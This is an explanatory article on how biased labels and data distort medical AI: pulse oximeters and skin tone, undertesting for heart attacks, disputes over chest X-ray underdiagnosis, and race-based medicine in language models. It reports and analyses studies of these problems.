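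A manufacturer could recalibrate a device on a balanced group and check whether the gap persists. The pig experiments suggest that it would, since pigment changed the light signal itself. Better design may still reduce the gap. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* cites a study of volunteers with dark skin and poor blood flow in which one manufacturer's device missed low oxygen in 30.2% of readings and another's in 7.9%.

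A hospital that builds a model from stored readings could estimate the error of its own devices by taking blood samples from a random selection of patients who already have an arterial line and recording their skin tone. It can't change the calibration curve, and more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

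## Heart attacks that were never tested for

A model that predicts heart attacks usually learns from recorded diagnoses, and a hospital can record a diagnosis only if someone orders the tests. The main test measures troponin in the blood, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If doctors test women less readily than men at the same risk, they will miss more heart attacks in women, and the records will make women look healthier than they are.

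This is a case of selective labels. By 1983, medical statisticians had described much the same problem under the name "verification bias", which arises when only some patients get the definitive test that would show whether an earlier judgment was right. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a difference in testing between patients at equal risk.

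### One gap in testing, coded two ways

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men come to a hospital with chest symptoms, and 100 in each group are having a heart attack. Doctors test 200 of the women and find 60 heart attacks. They test 300 of the men and find 90. A developer then has to decide what to do with the 1,500 patients who had no test.

| Heart-attack rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
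| Recorded, counting untested patients as healthy | 6% | 9% |
| Recorded, dropping untested patients | 30% | 30% |
| True rate among untested patients | 5% | 1.4% |

Counting the untested as healthy puts 40 false labels in the women's records and 10 in the men's, which is measurement bias. If a hospital used the resulting rates of 6% and 9% to decide whom to test, it would test even fewer women. Developers often count untested patients as healthy. Chang and colleagues point out that many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use definitions under which a patient without a laboratory test cannot be labeled as having the condition.

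Dropping the untested patients removes every false label but introduces representation bias. The 500 remaining patients are three times as likely to be having a heart attack as the people who attend, and only 40% of them are women. The gap in care is the same as before, and the type of bias has changed only because the developer coded the untested patients differently. Two of Suresh and Guttag's examples, diagnosis as a faulty proxy and a sample of screened patients, can therefore result from the same decision about whom to test.

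The doctors missed 40% of the heart attacks in women and 10% of those in men. Dropping untested patients from the data also hides this gap, because all the missed heart attacks were in those patients. Tests found a heart attack in 30% of the tested patients in both groups, so a hospital that compared only these rates would think its doctors treated women and men alike.

For false labels, a developer can estimate which untested patients were ill. For a skewed sample, the developer can give extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. Finding out what happened to the untested patients takes more work, but it is more reliable and works for both problems. *Gender bias revisited* (Bösner, Haasenritter and colleagues, 2011) followed 1,212 consecutive patients with chest pain at 74 German general practices. Six months later, an independent panel reviewed every patient's data and decided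 what had caused the pain.

### Do doctors test women less often?

Real gaps in testing seem smaller than the invented one. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, studied 64,404 adults with chest pain in Western Australia. Emergency departments gave troponin tests to 44.9% of the men and 43.1% of the women. They also rated women as less urgent, even when the researchers matched patients by age and other illnesses. But within 30 days, 9.2% of the men and 4.4% of the women had died or had a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. Doctors may have tested women slightly less because women were at lower risk.

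These figures can't settle the question, because the 30-day outcome also depends on diagnosis. If nobody recognised a woman's heart attack and she survived, the study would count her as having had no event. The test counts look incomplete too. About 59% of the patients who died or had ACS had no troponin test on record, probably in part because the study counted only tests handled by the public laboratory service and taken before the patient left the emergency department.

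ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 40,979 patients at 25 American emergency departments. Women had modestly less cardiac testing than men after adjustment for other differences, and were also less likely to die or have a heart attack.

Some studies find no gap, or one in women's favour. Physician's Weekly (2021) reports a study of 34,715 emergency visits in which low-risk women received more appropriate testing than low-risk men and had better outcomes. *Sex-disparities in chest pain workup* (Titus, Ream and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,078 visits at a hospital with a standard procedure for chest pain and found no difference between men and women in non-invasive tests. But high-risk men were more likely than high-risk women to have an angiogram, an X-ray image of the heart's arteries (33% against 16%). The study included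 only patients who had already had two troponin tests, so it could not detect a gap in who got the first one.

Doctors may also be slower to suspect a heart attack in a woman. *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* gave surgeons a case that unfolded step by step, with either a male or a female patient. Of the surgeons given the male patient, 45.1% named a heart attack as their first diagnosis, compared with 21.7% of those given the female patient. By the end of the case, the shares who had named it did not differ significantly. In *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction*, women waited an average of 63 minutes for a doctor and men 43. All 4,859 patients had a diagnosed heart attack, so the study leaves out anyone whose heart attack went unrecognised.

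A woman who gets the test may still receive the wrong label. Healthy women tend to have less troponin in their blood than healthy men, and *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* concludes that a single cutoff for both sexes can therefore miss heart attacks in women. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* reports a study of 1,126 patients in which a more sensitive test with separate cutoffs raised the share of women with a diagnosis from 11% to 22%, and the share of men from 19% to 21%. The increases were much closer in Swedish data on 12,489 patients, where separate cutoffs raised diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, with no clear effect on later cardiovascular outcomes. A poor cutoff causes measurement bias however a developer handles untested patients.

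Testing can also differ by race. Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital. Black patients had significantly lower testing rates for seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. Troponin was not among the seven. The researchers note that lower testing rates don't prove undertesting, since the comparison did not hold risk constant.

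Some heart attacks would stay unrecorded even if doctors tested everyone who came in with symptoms. *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* (Harrison, 2022) cites an estimate that 170,000 people in the United States have a heart attack without symptoms each year.

### When unequal testing harms a model

Unequal testing doesn't always make a model work worse for one group than another. Chang and colleagues first consider two groups with the same mix of features and the same risk at any given set of features. Because the groups match in these ways, a model without group membership among its inputs performs equally well for both. In the invented hospital, it would learn an average rate of 7.5%, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

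They then simulated two groups, one with more high-risk patients. Undertesting the higher-risk group created a gap in model performance between the groups. When doctors instead undertested the lower-risk group, AUC differed by at most 0.01 between the groups, because there were fewer cases to miss. If women with chest pain really are at lower risk, as the Australian figures suggest, undertesting them might have little effect on how well a model ranks patients, though its predicted percentages for women could still be too low.

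This reassurance also depends on the same features indicating the same risk in both groups, which may not hold for heart attacks because symptoms can differ between women and men. A model that includes sex can still rank women correctly if doctors test them in order of their true risk, since the missed cases will be the least obvious ones. But if doctors look for the symptoms typical of men, they will miss some high-risk women, and the model will learn to rank those women low. Chang and colleagues' proofs assume that the features determine exactly who is ill, so real models may not match their results exactly.

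Changing the label helped in the health spending case but is less useful here. A troponin result already measures heart damage reasonably well, but only some patients were tested.

### A method for filling in missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction called Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). It starts with two models. One learns from tested patients to estimate who is ill, and the other uses each patient's features and group to estimate their chance of being tested. The method then uses the first model's estimates as provisional labels for untested patients, retrains that model on all patients, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

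For each patient, retraining tries to minimise

*L*(*Q*, *ŷ*) + *Q* × *L*(*ỹ*, *ŷt̂*).

Here *ŷ* is the new prediction, *t̂* is the estimated chance of a test, and *ỹ* is the recorded label, which is 0 for anyone untested. *Q* is the test result for tested patients and the provisional label for everyone else. *L* is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from a label.

The second term lowers the predictions for untested patients, but by less if doctors were unlikely to test them. If an untested patient has a provisional risk of 30%, one round considered alone would reduce the prediction to about 29% if the chance of a test was 20%, and to about 24% if it was 80%.

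In one set of simulations, DCEM had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815, but was less reliable. Its worst result was 0.623, while DCEM's was 0.768.

Chang and Wiens also tested DCEM on sepsis, using real records of 5,301 patients. About 90% of these patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true, then hid some of them according to invented testing rules. DCEM reached an AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the true labels. Three of the eight alternatives left a smaller gap between Black and White patients than DCEM did, although one of those three ranked patients worse than chance.

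DCEM assumes that the recorded features include every direct cause of the disease, that group membership gives no further information about who has the disease once those features are known, and that tests are accurate. It also requires that patients of every kind have some chance of being tested.

The invented hospital shows why the last assumption matters. Suppose 200 of the women have crushing chest pain, half of them because of a heart attack, and the other 800 have milder symptoms and no heart attacks. Doctors test a random 120 of the first group and a random 80 of the second, and find 60 cases. A model trained on the tested women learns rates of 50% and 0%, which are right for all 1,000 women. Now suppose instead that 60 of the heart attacks are among the women with crushing pain and 40 are among the others, and that doctors test all of the first group and none of the second. There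 are still 200 tests and 60 cases, but the model has no data on how often women with milder symptoms have heart attacks, and DCEM can't supply it.

### Disease that does not show on an electrocardiogram

Filling in labels can also fail when doctors decide whom to test using information that the model lacks. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies this problem in models that predict ACS from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some kinds of ACS leave clear signs on an ECG, but others can occur with a normal one.

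In this invented example, 100 patients in each column have disease that causes alarming symptoms but doesn't show on the ECG. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among those with a normal ECG, they test 80% of the patients with alarming symptoms and 5% of the rest.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disease that the ECG does not show | 100 | 100 |
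| Disease that the ECG shows | 0 | 300 |
| Patients tested | 125 | 900 |
| Share with disease, tested patients | 64% | 40% |
| Share with disease, untested patients | 2.3% | 40% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a higher risk. This is true of those patients, because doctors rarely test someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them. Among untested patients, a normal ECG means a lower risk, so the model ranks them in the wrong order.

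Reweighting by ECG leaves the rate at 64%, because it gives every tested patient with a normal ECG the same weight. If the developer also knew about the symptoms, they could count each of the 80 tested patients who had them as a quarter of a patient, and each of the other 45 as 19 patients. The rate would then be 20 out of 875, or 2.3%, which is the correct rate for the untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues found the same in a simulation where 70% of cases were invisible to the model. The AUC among untested patients was 0.378, and weighting by the model's input alone did not change it. Weighting by the true chance of a test, which included information hidden from the model, raised it to 0.638. Training only on the visible kind of disease also gave 0.638, but the predicted percentages were less accurate because they left out the invisible cases. The ranking reversed (AUC below 0.5) only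 when testing was selective and some disease was invisible. With the most selective testing, it reversed once invisible disease made up about 35–40% of cases.

The researchers then studied real patients at the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. In 2,437 visits, the patient had cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube to the heart to examine its arteries. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test within ten days. The researchers trained three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery, and the models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

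Nobody knew which untested patients had ACS, so the team checked for major adverse cardiac events over the next 30 days. These events followed 12.7% of the untested patients' visits. The same three models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, meaning they tended to give higher scores to the patients who had fewer events.

To see whether the choice of label mattered, the team trained more models on 19,955 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had angiograms. It then applied these models to the untested patients at the first hospital.

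| What the model learned to predict | AUC for that label, Chongqing | AUC for 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery (OMI) | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack without the STEMI pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Any ACS | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |

Unstable angina is poor blood flow to the heart without enough damage for a troponin test to detect. Among untested patients, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest blocked-artery scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. With the unstable-angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome mixed the two patterns, with higher event rates at both ends of its scale, and was almost useless.

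Schubert and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a label that can be determined from the model's inputs, or add inputs such as symptoms and blood tests. Developers could instead correct for selection, but that requires knowing what led doctors to test.

The results in real patients have other possible explanations. Some events have nothing to do with missed ACS, and doctors may avoid stents and surgery in the frailest patients, who are more likely to die. Among catheterised patients, the unstable-angina model also tended to give lower scores to those who had events within 30 days (AUC 0.402), so its failure was not limited to untested patients. Many patients with heart attacks in its training data were probably labelled as not having unstable angina, so it could have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack.

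### When more data on women helps

In Suresh and Guttag's story, adding records of women fixed the heart-attack model because the labels were accurate. Extra records can also help if the developer drops untested patients and the recorded features explain who got a test, because including more tested women makes the estimates more precise.

If untested women still count as healthy, the invented hospital's recorded rate will stay at 6% however many women it adds to the data. Adding only women with confirmed heart attacks, as the researcher in the story did, supplies more examples of the cases doctors already recognise. If the missed cases involve milder symptoms, the model will still have few examples of them to learn from. Testing 100 of the women doctors would have left untested might help more, since it would find about five heart attacks of the kind missing from the records.

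## The dispute over why chest X-ray models miss disease

Models that read chest X-rays miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others, and researchers disagree about why. The models may have learned from doctors who underdiagnose certain patients, which would be label bias. But differences between groups, such as how common disease is, could produce a similar gap in error rates. A developer would need new labels to fix label bias, but might only have to adjust the model's cutoff to account for group differences.

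### The 2021 study

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used three public datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | A Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

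They trained the same kind of neural network on each dataset, and again on all three combined. The network received only the images. Its training labels came from software that recorded which diseases the radiologists' written reports mentioned. An image with no recorded disease got the label "no finding".

A hospital that used such a model to sort patients would give low priority to anyone the model labelled "no finding". The researchers therefore defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding". They used the same cutoff for all patients.

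In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. CheXpert and the combined data also showed higher rates for women and younger patients. But in ChestX-ray14, the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. Few patients in that test set were over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

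Groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that if the model were simply less accurate for these groups, it would make more errors of both kinds. They concluded that it was selectively labelling under-served patients as healthy. They acknowledged that the labels came from clinical records and might already contain doctors' bias.

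### Two explanations for the same errors

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the study could not identify the cause. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 and 14% to 21% of women under 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race. If a model uses one cutoff for all groups, such differences can produce unequal error rates even if every label is correct.

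Suppose an X-ray can look clear, ambiguous or abnormal. At any age, 60% of healthy patients have clear X-rays, 30% have ambiguous ones and 10% have abnormal ones. Among ill patients, the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. If 10% of older patients are healthy, an older patient with an ambiguous X-ray has a 25% chance of being healthy. If 20% of younger patients are healthy, a younger patient with the same X-ray has a 43% chance. A model that labels patients "no finding" when their chance of being healthy is above 30% will give that label only to the younger patient.

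Suppose instead that only 10% of younger patients are healthy, but doctors record some ill ones as healthy. Out of 1,000 younger patients, they miss 30 ill patients with clear X-rays, 30 with ambiguous ones and 40 with abnormal ones. The records again list 20% as healthy, and the model learns a 50% chance of "no finding" for an ambiguous X-ray. The table compares the model's predictions with the records in each case.

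| | Older patients | Younger patients who are healthier | Younger patients whom doctors underdiagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as "no finding" | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded disease that the model misses | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| False alarms among those recorded as healthy | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of the model's "no finding" results that are wrong | 60% | 47% | 44% |

In both versions, the model misses more disease in younger patients and raises fewer false alarms. The last row also matches the 2021 study, which found that a "no finding" result was more often correct for younger people and for women. A higher miss rate alongside a lower false-alarm rate therefore can't show that the labels were biased. CheXpert's "no finding" percentages come from the disputed labels, so they can't show that younger women were healthier either.

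Both versions require a model that can tell younger patients from older ones, which is easy to do from chest X-rays. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to identify patients' demographic groups from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.93 for age, 0.94 to 0.95 for race and at least 0.98 for sex.

If the younger patients really are healthier, raising their cutoff to 50% would give both age groups the same error rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued against separate cutoffs because they are unreliable for small groups, depend on racial categories with unclear boundaries, and may equalise error rates only by making the model worse for some patients. The researchers also argued that a difference in prevalence would not justify unequal rates of missed disease.

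If doctors underdiagnose the younger patients, the labels need replacing. The test is also unreliable because, as Bernhardt and colleagues point out, its labels contain the same errors as the training labels. In the last column of the table, the model misses 15% of recorded disease but 20% of actual disease. A model that correctly flagged patients whom doctors had missed would appear to raise more false alarms in the underdiagnosed group. The 2021 study found fewer false alarms in under-served groups, so its models were probably not correcting the doctors' mistakes.

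The software that read the reports is another source of error. Compared with radiologists' labels, its CheXpert labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding". This score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Nobody had checked whether the software was equally accurate for every group of patients.

A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), also criticised the study. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news article in *The Pathologist*, the original team agreed with several of the critics' points, including those about prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software. They maintained that the datasets contained biases that developers must address before using such models in clinics.

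The 2021 study shows that an ordinary way of building these models produced unequal error rates, at least as measured against the available labels. Bernhardt and colleagues show that these rates don't reveal the cause. They did not retrain the models or relabel any images, so they don't show that prevalence was responsible. They also state that they are not suggesting the models are fair.

### Differences in prevalence, presentation and annotation

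In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) turn this criticism into a general scheme for medical images. They divide the information in an image into signs of disease, *X*_Z, and signs of group membership, *X*_A. The recorded label is *Y*. A dataset is unbiased if

*P*(*Y* | *X*_Z, *X*_A) = *P*(*Y* | *X*_Z).

Once someone knows what the disease looks like in the image, also knowing the patient's group does not help them predict the label. This rule can fail in three ways.

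| Disparity | Meaning | Unfair example | Closest type of data bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A disease is more common in one group's records | Unequal access to skin clinics changes which patients appear in the data | Historical or representation bias |
| Presentation | The same disease looks different across groups | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later | No single match |
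| Annotation | Labelling standards or accuracy differ across groups | Software labels reports in one language less accurately | Label bias |

A disparity can also be fair. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and breast cancer can look different in men and women because their breast density differs. Jones and colleagues want models to use such differences. They suggest imagining an unbiased setting where a hospital might use the model, and asking whether the difference would still exist there.

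Jones and colleagues' scheme matches label bias fairly well, but not measurement bias in general. A label that is equally poor for everyone is measurement bias but creates no annotation disparity. A faulty scanner that makes disease harder to see in one group is measurement bias in a feature, but they would call it a presentation disparity. If the disease looks different in that group for biological reasons, the problem may be aggregation bias.

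Differences in disease prevalence between groups can reflect historical bias, if injustice has made one group sicker, or representation bias, if sick people in that group can't reach the clinic.

The scheme has no separate category for errors caused by having too few images of a group, as with the skin-image classifiers. Jones and colleagues ask what a perfect model would learn from a dataset, and such a model would need no extra examples, so they would count these errors as algorithmic bias. But for developers with limited data, the shortage of images may be the main problem.

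The scheme still helps in choosing a remedy. Resampling can correct an unfair prevalence disparity, but an unfair annotation disparity needs new labels. Jones and colleagues know of no general solution to unfair presentation disparities except better data.

*Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead sorts 29 sources of bias by five steps in building and using a model. Many can enter at several steps. For example, a hospital's unequal admissions to intensive care can affect both the data it collects and the outcome a model learns to predict. The list helps developers check for problems, but it is less useful for deciding which source of bias caused a particular gap.

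### Testing label errors by experiment

Researchers can test the effect of label errors by adding them deliberately. Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. They repeated this for 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, using skin and eye images as well as chest X-rays.

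They expected the damage to depend on how easily a model could identify the group. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain pattern have a disease, and relabelling lowers the recorded rate to 45% in the affected group but leaves it at 60% in the other. A model that can tell the groups apart learns both rates, and with a cutoff of 50% it misses the disease in the affected group. If the groups are equally large and the model can't tell them apart, it predicts 52.5% for all patients with the pattern and still detects the disease.

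The results matched this expectation. Accuracy did not fall significantly where group membership was hard to identify (AUC below 0.9). Where membership was easier to identify, the affected group usually lost more accuracy than the other. The AUC was above 0.9 for age, sex and race on chest X-rays, so models trained on these images are especially vulnerable to label bias. The experiment does not show how many of the original labels were wrong.

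*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) studied models that outline breast tumours in magnetic resonance images. It used two sets of labels for the same patients. Expert radiologists drew one set of outlines, the gold standard, and an automatic program produced the other, of the kind that many real datasets rely on.

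The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes. If a model and an expert each outline 100 units of tissue and 75 units overlap, the score is 0.75. The gap is the difference between the average scores of the best-scoring and worst-scoring age groups. To prevent group size from affecting the results, the researchers used 349 patients from each of three age groups. The table leaves out the middle group.

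| Training data | Labels used for testing | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.0559 |
| Expert labels | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.0399 |
| Some younger patients' labels replaced with automatic ones | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.0419 |
| Some older patients' labels replaced with automatic ones | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.0571 |
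| Equal numbers of hard cases in each age group | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.0361 |
| Automatic labels | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.0661 |

The first two rows describe the same model making the same predictions, but testing it against the automatic labels made the gap look 40% larger. Training on automatic labels made the gap 66% larger even when the researchers tested against expert labels. This is good evidence that biased labels can widen a gap, although with 349 patients per group the margin of error on each gap is about 0.03.

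The evidence against label quality as a cause of the original gap is weaker. Parikh and colleagues report that the gap remained stable when they replaced some expert labels with automatic ones. But it rose to 0.0571 when they replaced older patients' labels. They also replaced a label only when the automatic outline was already close to the expert's, so the change in quality was small.

Balancing the number of hard cases did not remove the gap either. Younger patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, so hard cases may differ between age groups. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger patients' images are intrinsically harder to learn from, which would be a presentation disparity. But dense breast tissue can also hide the edge of a tumour from radiologists, so errors in the expert labels might explain part of the remaining gap.

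The chest X-ray studies trained and tested their models on labels with the same errors. Parikh and colleagues did not report results for a model both trained and tested on automatic labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a test would hide the gap.

Most datasets have no second set of labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, propose looking for places where a model's high-confidence prediction differs from the label on an image it was not trained on. They then compare how often this happens in each group, and whether the labels tend to include too much or too little. They acknowledge that the model's own systematic errors can produce the same differences.

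### Results from newer models

Newer models can learn about X-rays without a separate disease label for each image. CheXzero, a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text), learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled directly. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three common findings, and its accuracy was similar to or better than that of three other radiologists. But its rates of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than those radiologists' rates did.

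This result answers part of the criticism of the 2021 study, because the test labels did not come from software that read reports. The radiologists and the model judged the same images, so harder cases in some groups can't easily explain why the model had larger gaps than the radiologists did. But Yang and colleagues used a single cutoff for each finding, so the model could still have learned differences in prevalence from its training data. It could also have learned doctors' biases from the reports.

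They also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in a Spanish dataset. The share of cases missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and patients over 80 for 45 findings. Some of these estimates are probably unreliable, such as the 100-point age gap for tracheostomy tubes, which appeared in only 163 images.

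In November 2026, Askari and Golnari's *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reported gaps in underdiagnosis between patient groups for classifiers built on two newer image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. On CheXpert, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 points higher than for the largest age group with BiomedCLIP and 13.6 with RAD-DINO. The rate for Black patients was 9.5 and 10.6 points higher, respectively, than for White patients. The rates for men and women were nearly equal. As in 2021, the pattern differed on ChestX-ray14.

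Askari and Golnari then removed much of the information about age, sex and race from the image models' output. The gap for patients under 40 fell to 5.4 points with BiomedCLIP and 10.1 with RAD-DINO, while average AUC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. The Black–White gap fell to 4.4 and 9.6 points, but the larger of these changes could be due to chance. The smaller age gap fits both explanations in the invented example, because a model that can't identify younger patients can't treat their ambiguous X-rays differently.

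*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) found no gaps by age or sex in five models' answers to 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 images. Every age and sex group had the same number of images with and without each of seven findings. This balance matters because some diseases are easier to miss than others. In the 2021 study, for example, lung lesions were more common among the patients the model missed than among ill patients generally.

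Matching the diseases in the test would not remove a gap that a model had learned from unequal prevalence in its training data, so the result suggests these models had learned no large gap of that kind. But the researchers had no data on race, and some of the models were too inaccurate for the comparison to mean much. Three had overall accuracy between 50% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%, and two of those answered "no" to every question about a collapsed lung. *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that write X-ray reports, several of which had small gaps between groups but performed much worse overall than the best models.

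Vision-language models can also produce unequal diagnoses without using the X-ray. *Hearsay* (2026) found that such models still gave diagnoses when the image was missing, and that these diagnoses varied with the patient's demographic description. The differences were in the same direction as known disparities in chest X-ray classifiers. Relabeling the X-rays would not fix a gap that came from the text.

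## Medical language models trained on text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text written by people. This text has no defined patient population and no correct medical answer attached to each passage, so historical, representation and measurement bias are harder to tell apart than in a table of patient data.

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of websites, books and other writing. People then rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

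In pre-training, the label is the next word in the text. It always matches what the author wrote, but it is only a proxy for what is medically correct. Suppose 60 of 100 passages on a topic give an outdated formula and 40 give the current one. The model's expected error is lowest when it assigns the outdated formula a 60% probability, just as the childbirth calculator's was lowest when it predicted each group's recorded success rate.

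### Discarded formulas for lungs and kidneys

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nine questions, five times each. Physicians checked the answers for discredited claims about race and found some in every chatbot's answers.

One such claim concerned lung capacity. Doctors measure how much air a patient can breathe out and compare it with the normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas lowered the normal value for Black patients, and one answer from GPT-4 put the difference at 10–15%. Suppose the normal value is 4.0 litres and a patient breathes out 3.0. That is 75% of normal, and a doctor who investigates anything below 80% would look for lung disease. If the formula lowers the normal value by 15%, to 3.4 litres, the same patient is at 88% of normal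 and appears healthy.

Older equations for estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, also used race. They gave Black patients a higher estimate at the same creatinine level. Some answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 included false claims about Black people's muscle mass to justify the difference. The race-based kidney equations appeared in answers even when the question didn't mention race, while the lung claims appeared only when it did.

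The errors did not appear every time. If a chatbot gives an outdated formula in 20% of its answers, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five tests will all miss it 33% of the time.

All the chatbots rejected the myth that White people have larger brains but repeated false claims about racial differences in skin thickness. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings may have corrected answers on sensitive subjects where the misinformation is well known, but they add that nobody outside the companies can know because the training process isn't public.

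An old textbook with a race-based formula is a source of historical bias because it accurately records how doctors used to practise. If the training data contains too many old textbooks, it covers too little current medicine, which resembles representation bias. If the model is supposed to give correct medical advice, the old text is also a poor proxy for that advice, which is measurement bias.

More text would help only if it had a different mix of outdated and current content. In the invented example, another 10,000 passages with the same mix would leave the outdated formula at 60%. To bring it down to 5%, the developers would have to add 1,100 passages with the current formula. Deleting 58 of the 60 outdated passages would have about the same effect.

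### Tests that change only the patient's description

Researchers can also give a model the same case several times, changing only the patient's race, sex or income. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) did this with 19 teaching cases in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. In seven of the cases, changing race or gender significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. For a teenager with a sore throat caused by glandular fever, GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every White patient but for only 64% of Hispanic men and 64% of Asian men. It ranked gonorrhoea first for the remaining Hispanic and Asian men.

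Across all the cases, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients. But its biases didn't always match those of doctors, who tend to undertreat pain in Black patients. In one pain case, it rated White men as more likely to be exaggerating than Black, Hispanic or Asian patients of either sex.

Zack and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to invent patients with each of 18 conditions. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women, but GPT-4 made the patient Black in 97% of 1,000 cases. Accurate data on who has the disease would not produce so high a figure. The researchers used a "temperature" of 0.7, a sampling setting that favours likelier options, but this would raise a 70% chance only to about 77%, and other settings gave similar results. The cause may be that medical writing mentions race more often when a patient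 fits the expected pattern, though the study did not examine the training text. When the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it produced too many Black and female patients for every disease.

In a much larger 2025 study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six from each model for each version of a case. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and that guidelines did not justify the differences.

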